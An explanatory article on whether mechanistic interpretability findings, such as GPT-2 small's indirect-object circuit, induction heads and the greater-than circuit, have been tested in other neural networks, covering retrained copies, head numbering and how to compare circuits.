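# How often interpretability findings are tested on more than one neural network

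## What does it mean to test a mechanism on another network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. The field exists because nobody designs a network's inner workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process, but the network learns its abilities from data, usually without anyone understanding how. Researchers then divide the trained network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal by altering the parts. They hope to find a mechanism, which is an account of which internal parts produce a behaviour and how.

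Researchers often work out a mechanism in a single network. Finding out whether it holds in any other network takes a separate experiment.

### One sentence, one circuit

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, example by example, to improve the network's outputs. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good language model predicts "Mary".

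In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model, small enough to study part by part. The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

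The text passes through 12 layers in order. Each layer reads from a running store of numbers kept for every token, and adds to it. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head computes how much weight to give every token so far, then copies information from those tokens in those proportions. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are mainly responsible for its predictions on the Mary sentence and others like it. Those heads and the connections between them make up a circuit, a small set of network components said to carry out one task.

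Roughly, some heads in the IOI circuit detect that "John" occurs twice, and another group uses that signal to steer attention away from "John". At the end of the sentence, the name mover heads, which include head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The main evidence for such roles comes from activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input to see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the steps in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher picks two similar inputs that differ in one respect, such as the Mary sentence and a copy with three unrelated names. The researcher runs the network on the three-name sentence and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Mary sentence with the activity of one component, such as head 9.9, replaced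 by the saved version. If "Mary" is no longer more probable than "John", head 9.9 was carrying information needed for the answer. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest.

Wang and colleagues used a refinement that blocks the replaced activity from passing through other heads on its way to the output. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 this way produced a large drop. Putting the wrong activity into a good run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting the right activity into a spoiled run tests whether it is sufficient, and the results can differ. GPT-2 small has backup heads that start copying the name only when an experimenter disables the regular name movers, so a test of necessity can make a name mover look less important than it normally is.

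### Universality

All of this took place in one set of weights. It should carry over to other networks if universality holds. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. (A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle.) In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality as the last of three claims that they called "deliberately speculative". They compared these to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, and noted that Schwann's last claim was badly wrong.

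Olah and colleagues' evidence came from image networks. They found detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in four networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They also saw a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on pictures of places instead of the usual object photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal and said that better evidence would require characterising several features, showing that those same features form in many networks, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation between two networks' neurons isn't enough, because detectors for different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies, can respond to many of the same pictures.

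If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features and look for each one in every new network. If it is mostly false, Olah and colleagues wrote, the field would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that they stop changing every year. They also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons transfer and researchers must relearn others for each network.

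### Four ways to re-test a finding

"Replication" can mean four different exercises here, and only one of them needs a second network.

The easiest check is to rerun the original code. Wang and colleagues published theirs, so anyone can run the same programs on the same copy of GPT-2 small. Matching results show that the published numbers come from the published code, but they don't rule out a bug, which would produce the same wrong numbers again.

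Reimplementing the study takes more work. A second team reads the paper, writes its own programs and applies them to GPT-2 small. This can expose bugs and choices that affected the result but that the paper didn't report.

Researchers can also apply a new method to the same network. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Certified Circuits* for GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Circuit searches are sensitive to the example sentences used, so their method repeats the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components selected almost every time. On the standard IOI sentences, the resulting circuit was as accurate as the one from the ordinary search but had 58% fewer connections. The network was the same in both cases, so a published circuit depends partly on the search procedure, a point that *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) makes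 in general terms.

In a new-network test, researchers look for a published mechanism in a network other than the one where it was first found. A finding can pass every same-network check and still be a quirk of one training run. The same-network checks are still worth doing first, because a failed new-network test is hard to interpret when nobody has ruled out a mistake in the original finding.

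### What can differ between two networks

How much a test on a second network shows depends on how that network differs from the first. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) identifies a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Researchers can change any of these, and can also look at the same network at different points in its training.

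The smallest change is to the training seed, the random number that sets a network's starting weights and, often, the order of its training data. A network with the same design and data but a different training seed is a retrained copy. The largest public collection of retrained copies builds on Pythia, a family of language models made for research. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, which makes ten per size with the originals. The seed changes both the starting weights and how the text is cut, because the training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length. If two copies differ internally, we can't tell from the seed alone which of these caused the difference.

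A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights saved during training. Every Pythia run in the collection has 154 of them, from the untrained network at step 0 to step 143,000. Checkpoints let a researcher see when a mechanism forms and whether it lasts. But finding a mechanism at several checkpoints of one run is weak evidence for universality, because those checkpoints all share the same starting weights and data order.

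Size is a bigger change, since larger networks usually have more layers and more heads. The 14-million-weight Pythia has six layers of four heads, while GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12, so their heads can't be paired one to one. Changing the model family alters nearly everything at once, including details of the design, the training text, how text is split into tokens, and the training recipe. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites work that looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family as GPT-2 small, and in Pythia models, which belong to a different family.

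Researchers can also keep the design the same and vary the training data. Trott cites a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues compared language models trained on different languages and reported analogous circuits.

Finding a mechanism again in another family supports universality more than finding it in a retrained copy, because more differs between the networks. But failing to find it is more informative in a retrained copy, where the seed is the only possible cause. Trott treats retrained copies as the minimum case because if findings can't carry over between networks with the same design and data, it is hard to see where they would.

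### Two meanings of "multi-seed"

Many interpretability methods involve randomness. They draw random examples, pick random components for comparison, or train an add-on network to help interpret the main one. The analysis seed is the number that sets this randomness. A paper that reports results "across seeds" may have varied either the analysis seed or the training seed, which are very different experiments.

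Anani and colleagues varied the analysis seed in a test headed "Stability Across Random Seeds". They ran their whole search 40 times for each of 100 categories of photograph, and the seed determined which example pictures the method dropped in each round. To compare two runs, they divided the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. The average was 0.973, where 1 means identical circuits. This is good evidence that the method gives consistent results. But the image network had the same weights in all 40 runs, so the figure provides no evidence about what a retrained copy would contain.

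References to seeds can be misleading. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes retraining from scratch under two additional seeds, but this refers to dictionaries, add-on components used to analyse CLIP, a network that relates images to text. CLIP's own image-processing part was unchanged. The rankings of its heads under the different seeds agreed almost perfectly, with rank correlations of at least 0.989. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), "multi-seed" refers to repeated random draws of heads to disable as a control, in language models whose weights never change.

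Running several analysis seeds is still useful. In that last paper, the control result first reported for a one-billion-weight Pythia was 36.05%. Eight new draws averaged 8%, and the first was the highest of the nine, so that number alone would have badly misled readers about the control.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested its finding on new networks by varying the training seed. It first identified attention heads that seemed to help settle the meaning of ambiguous words, mainly in two Pythia models, one with 14 million weights and one with 410 million. It then repeated the same procedure on nine versions of the smaller model, each trained from a different seed, at all 154 checkpoints.

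When it is unclear whether a study tested more than one network, it helps to check whether the network's weights differ between runs. If the researchers downloaded one model and analysed it ten times, they varied the analysis seed, regardless of how they labelled the results.

### Why head 9.9 has no counterpart by number

Suppose someone retrains GPT-2 small from a new seed and wants to know whether head 9.9 is still a name mover. The obvious move is to look at head 9.9 of the retrained copy. It is also a mistake, and the reason is simple arithmetic. An attention layer adds up what its heads produce:

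output = h₀(x) + h₁(x) + … + h₁₁(x)

An attention layer sums its heads' outputs, so reordering the heads, with each head's weights moved along with it, doesn't change the function the layer computes. Li and Shen (2026) write this out in full in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) contains the same observation. Twelve heads can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Training doesn't favour any of these orders, so the job done by head 9 in one network can be done by a head in any position in another.

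In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language companion to his paper, Trott notes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, but the layer number is not, since later layers work on the output of earlier ones. He imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small Pythia model track noun phrases, and asks what a reader could expect to find in a different model. The head numbers won't carry over, but broader findings might, such as the existence of noun-phrase heads or their rough depth in the network.

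So researchers who compare retrained copies have to match heads by some property other than their number. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 50 copies of each of their small designs and five of each version of GPT-2 small, and matched heads by where they attend. A head's attention forms a table showing how much each token draws on each earlier one. Given the same sentence, two copies produce tables with the same rows and columns, so the tables can be compared directly. For each head in one copy, Bali and colleagues computed the cosine similarity (a measure of likeness between lists of numbers) with every head in the same layer of another copy, averaged it over a set of sentences, and took the highest value. They then averaged these highest values over all the other copies to get the head's stability.

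This deals with the numbering problem, but matching heads by attention is a weaker test than matching them by function. In the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two "negative" name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to names much as the ordinary name movers do but make the model less likely to output the name they attend to. A comparison of attention tables could therefore match a name mover in one copy with a negative name mover in another, even though the two have opposite effects.

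### When two circuits count as the same

"The same circuit" therefore needs a definition. Trott borrows an approach from neuroscience, where researchers generalise about types of cell even though no two brains match cell for cell. He proposes five axes of correspondence, or respects in which mechanisms in different networks might agree. The example claims below use name mover heads to illustrate his templates and are not findings.

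| Axis | What has to correspond | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | All the networks contain heads that copy the remaining name to the output. |
| Developmental | When they form in training | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in every network. |
| Positional | Where they are | These heads sit about halfway through the layers in every network. |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | These heads sit in the layer just after the heads that suppress the repeated name. |
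| Configurational | Where they lie in the space of possible weights | The weights of these heads occupy the same region in every network. |

Trott describes functional agreement as "probably the only strictly necessary axis". He argues that different systems often perform the same computation in different ways, as evolution shows, so a name mover that forms late or sits in an unusual layer is still a name mover. Agreement on the other axes makes it more plausible that two circuits are alike, and disagreement can be informative if it corresponds to another difference between the networks, such as size. His best example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. He says induction heads in different models agree on function, timing, relative depth and connections, but as far as he knows, nobody has tested them on the remaining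 axis, the configurational one.

That gap is easy to understand, because raw weights are hard to compare. A head decides where to attend by multiplying two sets of numbers, its queries Q and its keys K. Li and Shen show that for any invertible matrix M,

(QM)(KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QKᵀ

so one can rewrite a head's weights in endlessly many ways without changing where it attends, although some designs restrict the choice. Two heads could look unrelated weight by weight and behave identically. Anyone making a configurational claim has to bring the two networks into common coordinates first.

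On the functional axis, it is hard to decide how finely to describe the function. Giving the same answer, such as "Mary", is not enough, because two networks may reach it by different routes. A very strict test could require all seven classes of head in the IOI circuit, connected in the same way. Most useful claims fall between these extremes, and a network can pass a loose version of the test but fail a strict one. The type of evidence also matters. In his own work on Pythia, Trott measured where heads attend, which he grants is not enough to establish what they do.

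Sun and Toneva try to avoid choosing a description of the mechanism. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test for equivalence, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. Then they compare the internal activity of all the variants. If two networks share a mechanism, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as closely as it resembles the first.

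Sun and Toneva tested this method on networks whose procedures they already knew. The networks decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not distinguish the procedures, but the similarity score did. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, and it was highest between networks built on the same procedure. However, using the method on a real language model requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. For the IOI task, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other teams had already mapped in GPT-2 and Pythia.

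## How many well-known findings have been checked on another network?

Nobody appears to have published a direct count of how many networks each interpretability paper studies. Several teams have counted interpretability papers for other reasons, and their figures help a little. The record for individual findings is better but incomplete. Researchers published some findings with evidence from several networks, and gathered such evidence for others piecemeal over several years.

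### What the counts of papers measure

The most useful figures come from research on grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, up to July 2025, on how well language models handle syntax. It breaks them down into 3,074 results and records the model behind each one. 30% of the results came from BERT, an early Google language model, and 58% came from BERT and its variants. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and the multilingual mBERT) accounted for 62%.

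The 30% is BERT's share of the results, so it doesn't show how many papers studied only BERT. BERT would supply a third of the results if every paper tested it equally with two other models, but also if a third of the papers tested only BERT and the rest each tested one other model. The figures do show that general claims about what language models learn about grammar rest mostly on one group of related networks.

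In their review, Graichen and colleagues found that 59% of studies used only bidirectional models, 28% used only causal models, and 13% compared the two. Bidirectional models such as BERT read a whole sentence at once, while causal models such as GPT-2 read from left to right and predict the next token. So 87% of the studies offer no evidence on whether a result holds for both types. Some of those studies will have covered several networks of one type, so the share that used a single network is at most 87% and probably well below that.

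Researchers compare networks more readily when a test needs only a model's outputs, because they can run the same test on another model. BLiMP, for example, is a set of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Eleven papers in the review reported BLiMP scores by category of grammar, with an average of 31 results per category, or nearly three per paper. Checking a mechanism takes more work because researchers must find the relevant parts again in each network. Only 19% of the studies in the review used methods that intervene on a network's internals. The review's public database lists the models in each article, so somebody could use it to count networks per paper, at least for syntax.

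Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, looked at interpretability more broadly because they were building software for experiments on very large models and wanted to know which models researchers used. They started with the 411 works cited in one survey of the field and kept the 184 that ran experiments on openly downloadable transformers, the same type of network as GPT-2. They recorded only the largest model in each paper, so a paper on GPT-2 small alone would get the same entry as a paper on GPT-2 small and five smaller models. They also dropped papers that used only custom models. This excludes many of the researchers best placed to train several copies of a network, because they already train their own small ones.

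Their data better show how far the models under study lag behind the best ones. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. In 2024, the median publicly released model was 10.3 times the size of the median model in the papers, up from 2.7 times in 2019–2020. A typical finding would have to hold across a large gap in size to describe the models that most people use.

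The largest of these surveys, *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), began with 14,676 papers on interpreting language-processing models and kept 2,009. A language model labelled each paper's research field, its type of method, and whether the method was causal, among other attributes. The listed attributes don't include the number of networks tested. The same procedure could probably add it with little extra effort, though someone would need to check the labels by hand, since papers often mention models that they don't test.

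In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a project's code and data, reruns the experiments, and works through a checklist that includes whether the finding holds in a new model. They applied the agent to 30 interpretability projects. AI agents had produced 20 of these, ten replicating known results and ten exploring open questions. Human researchers had written the other ten.

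The checklist item measures whether a finding carries over to another model when someone else tries it, not whether the original paper tested this. The standard for passing also varied. When the new model was a different size, the agent sometimes checked only for a general similarity, such as whether the early layers did a similar job, and the human experts considered this insufficient. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, largely because of errors in running the code. Many of the projects were produced by AI agents, so that rate doesn't describe the published literature, but the human-written repositories had execution failures too.

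### Single-network work as the norm

There is no count, so the best evidence on normal practice comes from researchers who know the literature. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) reviewed the field's progress in *A Toy Model of Universality* and wrote that "much of this work focuses on a single, small model". Their example was the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had studied only in GPT-2 small. They added that nobody had systematically studied how well mechanistic explanations carry over between models, or how serious a problem it is to rely on a single model.

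Three years later, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) reached much the same view in *Position*: "Most circuit analysis studies a single model—often a single checkpoint." They wrote that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, we typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a copy trained with another seed, or earlier in training.

Neither team counted papers, and both were arguing for studying more networks, so they had some reason to stress the gap. They are well placed to judge, though, because Chan and Nanda had worked on one of the field's best-known single-task studies and Biderman led the work that produced the Pythia models. Biderman and colleagues also name a study that compares networks, so they don't claim that every study uses only one. Both teams' judgement is probably right for circuit research, although nobody can say whether "most" means 60% of papers or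 95%. It may not hold for related research, such as the BLiMP comparisons.

A count based on the word "universality" would include papers that don't test whether a mechanism appears in a second network, because the word can also refer to mechanisms shared across tasks, which can be shown in a single network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the evidence on the universality of circuits as mixed, and one of the studies it discusses is of this kind. It found that the circuits for two different tasks reuse some of the same components, such as induction heads.

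### A tally of five findings

The table below covers five findings that meet two conditions. At least one of three works names each finding among the field's advances, and somebody has published evidence about it from more than one network. The three works are Chughtai and colleagues' paper, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), and the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

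The second condition limits what the table can show. It guarantees that every finding has had some kind of check, so the table can't reveal how many well-known findings have had none. It can show what sort of checks these five have had. Several other well-known findings are not in the tally:

- neurons that respond to the same concept in pictures and in words
- the places where language models store facts
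- the board positions that a model tracks as it plays Othello
- heads that suppress copying
- heads that move to the next item in a sequence, such as from Monday to Tuesday
- the pattern of activity that controls refusals
- the planning of rhymes, a finding from a closed commercial model.

Their absence is not evidence that they lack tests on other networks.

| Finding | Networks in the original study | Later tests on other networks | Result |
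|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors in image networks | Four networks of different design | Not surveyed | Present in all four |
| Induction heads | Language models of various sizes | Retrained copies: nine at each of four Pythia sizes, for one of the circuit's two parts | Similar timing in every copy; position varies |
| IOI circuit | GPT-2 small | Other sizes and families: GPT-2 medium and Pythia | Subject of the next section |
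| Greater-than circuit | GPT-2 small | Other sizes and families: Pythia, OLMo and Llama models. Retrained copies: no test found | Similar at a high level in Pythia; the components differ; the standard test fails in Llama |
| Modular addition | A one-layer transformer | Retrained copies: four in each of two designs | Same general algorithm; details vary with the seed |

"No test found" means that a search found none, though one may exist. "Not surveyed" means that the row is based only on the original study.

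The tally depends heavily on what counts as a check:

- **Any second network.** All five findings pass, as the selection rule guarantees.
- **Tests by the original authors.** At least two pass, curve detectors and induction heads. Modular addition makes a third if a follow-up by some of the same people counts, since Chan and Nanda worked on both the original study and the one with Chughtai that trained the copies.
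- **Retrained copies.** Modular addition passes outright. Induction heads pass in part, because the retrained copies in the table tested only one half of the mechanism.

These numbers describe five chosen findings and are not an estimate for the field. The result for retrained copies may reflect how easily researchers can train more networks. The networks that learn modular addition are tiny, so researchers can train many of them. Researchers studying language models usually use models that others have released, most of which differ in size or family rather than only in seed.

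### Induction heads: many models from the start

Induction heads are the field's best example of a mechanism that researchers have found again and again. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later mentions "Ada" again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Lovelace":

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head working at the first "Lovelace" attends to the token just before it. It adds to the numbers stored for "Lovelace" the information that "Ada" came before.
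2. In a later layer, the induction head working at the second "Ada" looks for a token that followed an earlier "Ada". It finds "Lovelace" and copies it towards the output.

The pair doesn't need to know anything about Ada Lovelace. It works for any repeated sequence, including nonsense.

Olsson and colleagues published the main study in 2022. According to Biderman and colleagues, it found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, at about the time that models improve at in-context learning, which is the ability to use earlier parts of a text to do better on later parts without any change to the weights. This was a claim about how networks develop, so a single finished network could not have supported it. The study also covered models of various sizes, and much of the agreement between models that Trott lists is based on it. Because the original study included evidence from several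 networks, nobody had to check later whether GPT-2 small was a special case.

Even for induction heads, agreement between networks has limits. Trott says the heads have the same connections by definition, since an induction head has to work with a previous-token head. But Chughtai and colleagues point to an appendix of the 2022 study, which notes that different circuits can produce induction heads. A new network may clearly have heads that complete repeated sequences, but it takes a separate test to find out whether those heads get their information by the same route as in other networks.

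Trott's own experiment tested the first half of the mechanism, the previous-token heads, in retrained copies. He used nine copies of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, at 16 points in training. Each network read sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For every head h, he calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the token just before it:

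R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A_h(i, j) is the share of head h's attention at token i that goes to token j. A perfect previous-token head would score 1.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Trott took the highest-scoring head in each network at each checkpoint and fitted a single curve to all 36 networks. The curve explained 95% of the variation. That figure is high partly because every network starts with almost no previous-token attention and ends with a lot, but also because the networks made the change at similar times. Larger models made it slightly earlier and more steeply, and they reached higher scores.

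The position of the strongest previous-token head was less regular. Its layer varied between copies of the same size, and varied more between sizes. A paper that reported the head's layer in one Pythia model would therefore have described something partly specific to that copy. A claim about when the head forms would have held up much better.

Later work has complicated the link between induction heads and in-context learning. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which in-context learning can be confined to an early stage of training, and other work suggesting that language models rely less on induction heads as they memorise each task in their weights. Trott also notes a debate over how directly the heads contribute. Other networks clearly have induction heads, but what the heads do for a model's wider abilities is still disputed, and a tally with one row per finding would not show that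 difference.

Induction heads are also not a typical case. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses them as its worked example three times, for extracting features, finding circuits and studying training. They suit teaching because the mechanism is simple and researchers know it well. But Trott gives two reasons to expect them to recur more reliably than most mechanisms. They operate on tokens, the units that the network itself works with, rather than on a category that people devised. They also directly help predict the next token, which is what the model is trained to do. Both reasons apply less strongly to a circuit for a narrower skill, such as comparing two years.

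### Greater-than: one network, several methods

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small handles greater-than comparisons. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The end year should be later than the start year, so the next two digits should be above 32.

The usual score for this task adds up the probability that the model gives to later years and subtracts the probability that it gives to earlier ones:

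score = Σ p(y) over all y > YY − Σ p(y) over all y < YY

YY is the last two digits of the starting year, and p(y) is the probability the model assigns to the two-digit ending y. A model that put all its probability on later years would score 1. In one later measurement, GPT-2 small scored 0.817 and gave a valid year 99.2% of the time.

Hanna and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that does most of this computation. Attention heads bring information about the starting year to the end of the sentence. The last few MLPs then do most of the calculation, raising the probability of years after the starting year. An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is the part of a layer that processes each token's numbers separately, after the attention heads have moved information between tokens. Some individual neurons clearly promote later years and suppress earlier ones, and the boundary moves as the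 starting year changes. Hanna and colleagues also found related tasks that use the same circuit, which suggests that it does more than complete one sentence template.

Much of the follow-up work also used GPT-2 small, probably because people developing new methods for finding circuits need a known circuit to check them against, and the greater-than circuit is one. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), for example, treats Hanna and colleagues' circuit as the ground truth and compares its own method's output against it. Studies of this kind add to what we know about GPT-2 small, but none of them tests another network.

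They do show that the answer in GPT-2 small is less settled than the phrase "ground truth" implies. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied a different search method to 100 of Hanna and colleagues' examples and found a different set of attention heads. The two circuits performed almost equally well:

| What runs | Score | Valid year chosen |
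|---|---|---|
| All of GPT-2 small | 0.817 | 99.2% |
| Hanna and colleagues' circuit | 0.768 | 98.9% |
| The new circuit | 0.761 | 98.1% |

Both circuits kept all the MLPs, where most of the calculation happens according to Hanna and colleagues, so the choice of heads may matter less than it seems. If two different sets of heads in the same network can each count as the greater-than circuit, finding a third set in a new network doesn't show that the new network works differently.

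### The transcoder study

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most detailed re-examination of GPT-2 small. It used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is an added network trained to re-express a model's internal computation as more readable features, only a few of which are active at a time. A cross-layer transcoder takes the input to one layer's MLP and predicts the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later layers.

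Goodfire trained its transcoders on 100 million tokens of web text, which gave 589,824 features across GPT-2 small's 12 layers. The team then worked in three stages:

1. They ran one sentence, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and traced which features influenced the output.
2. For each of the ten most likely outputs, they kept the 16 most influential features.
3. They changed the starting year through about 100 values and measured how much each selected feature raised or lowered every possible ending year.

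In the third stage, the team copied an analysis that Hanna and colleagues had applied to neurons, so that it could compare the results, and found broad similarities. Some of the most influential features promoted large numbers, and the text that activated them most strongly often came just before a large number in a sequence. One responded to prices, percentages and measurements as well as dates.

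The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found adjusted to the starting year, but some of the top transcoder features hardly did. One promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of when the war began, so it could favour 62 as the end of a war that started in 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, and looked more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third wrongly promoted small numbers. The team also found a feature that promoted even end years after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

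The mismatch has at least three possible explanations, and the study can't separate them. GPT-2 small may use a messier procedure than the original paper described. The transcoders may break a clean procedure into odd pieces. The choice of features may also have caused the mismatch, because Goodfire selected them with a single sentence while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. Goodfire raises this last possibility and adds that the method for measuring a feature's effect was designed for transformers and may not suit transcoders. The team's conclusion that the work supports transcoders as a tool for finding interesting structure seems fair. The study examined only GPT-2 small, so despite the word "Replicating" in its title, it doesn't show whether any other network compares years in the same way.

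### Greater-than in other networks

Other teams have studied models besides GPT-2 small. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined several tasks, including greater-than, in Pythia models of different sizes and at many points in training. It focused on how circuits develop, but it also briefly analyzed the greater-than and IOI circuits to verify that Pythia's resembled the ones already known. Models of different sizes tended to learn each task after a similar number of training tokens. According to Biderman and colleagues, the high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the specific neurons that took part changed considerably. This is good evidence that the broad account of greater-than applies beyond GPT-2 small, but it doesn't support expecting the same parts in the same places.

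The standard test doesn't work on Llama-3-8B, a much larger model from Meta. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small got 100% of the greater-than examples right and Llama-3-8B got 0%. The cause seems to be how each model splits text into tokens. GPT-2 small splits 1732 into 17 and 32, so it can continue a sentence that stops after "17" with another two-digit token. Llama splits a four-digit year into three digits followed by one. Its training data presumably never had one two-digit token followed by another, so it produces blank space.

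The sentence template was built around one model's tokens, so it fails on Llama before researchers can test the mechanism. The 0% result therefore doesn't show that Llama can't tell which of two years is later. To test Llama carefully, researchers would first need to write a new version of the task and then show that it requires the same skill. A table that listed only "0%" would present a problem with the test as a finding about the network.

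Other models handle the original wording easily. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a version of OLMo that uses only some of its weights for each token. All three have about a billion active weights, and all three were right 99.6% of the time. It then looked for candidate heads by measuring how strongly each head attended from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the starting year. The top five heads were in different positions in each model. In Pythia they ran from layer 4 to layer 11, while in OLMo two of the five were in layer 2.

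Attention alone doesn't show that a head contributes to the answer, so researchers would still have to disable or patch each candidate on this list to test whether it does. The accuracy figures show that the skill is common across model families, but not whether the three models share a mechanism.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) makes the most direct comparison so far, applying one method to GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, two models of similar size from different families. In GPT-2 small, the method located the comparison of numbers in two attention heads. In Pythia-160M, it found five heads, each confirmed by disabling it, and a component in the MLPs of the last two layers. That component affected subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is", about as much as it affected comparing years, so it wasn't specific to numbers.

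The paper calls this a sharp contrast between the two models. Because the method was the same for both, the contrast is stronger evidence than a comparison of two separate papers would be. But the paper's account of GPT-2 small is hard to reconcile with the original one by Hanna and colleagues, who put the last MLPs at the centre of the calculation and whose circuit, as later studies list it, includes eight attention heads. If two methods give such different results for GPT-2 small, some of the difference between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M could also come from what the method happens to detect in each.

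The comparison also used only one copy of each model. Since the two models come from different families, many things besides the seed could explain why one appears to use two heads and the other five. Testing the effect of the seed would require no new training, because the PolyPythias collection already includes nine more copies of Pythia-160M. If the heads and MLP components involved varied widely across those copies, the seed alone might explain the contrast with GPT-2 small. If the copies all used about five heads and a shared MLP component, some difference between the two families would be a more likely explanation.

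## Does the indirect-object circuit appear in networks other than GPT-2 small?

The circuit's main steps appear in the other networks where researchers have traced them, but the exact heads differ. Researchers have looked for all or part of the circuit in at least eight model families. In GPT-2 medium and Pythia, they traced it step by step and found much the same procedure that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small. But heads of the same type sometimes have different functions in different networks, and two networks that differ only in their training seed can use different numbers of heads for the task.

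### The circuit in GPT-2 small

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues found that the main types of head work as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads, working with previous-token heads, supply the same information by another route.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. (S stands for the subject of "gave", which is John.) They pass it on to the name movers.
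3. The name movers, also working at "to", could attend to either name. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Once they had the name movers, they patched other heads one at a time to see which ones changed where the name movers attended. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

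The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the fourth word"). Wang and colleagues separated the two with sentences in which one signal was right and the other wrong. Both had an effect, but position had the larger one. The distinction matters when testing another network, which could get the right answer with either signal.

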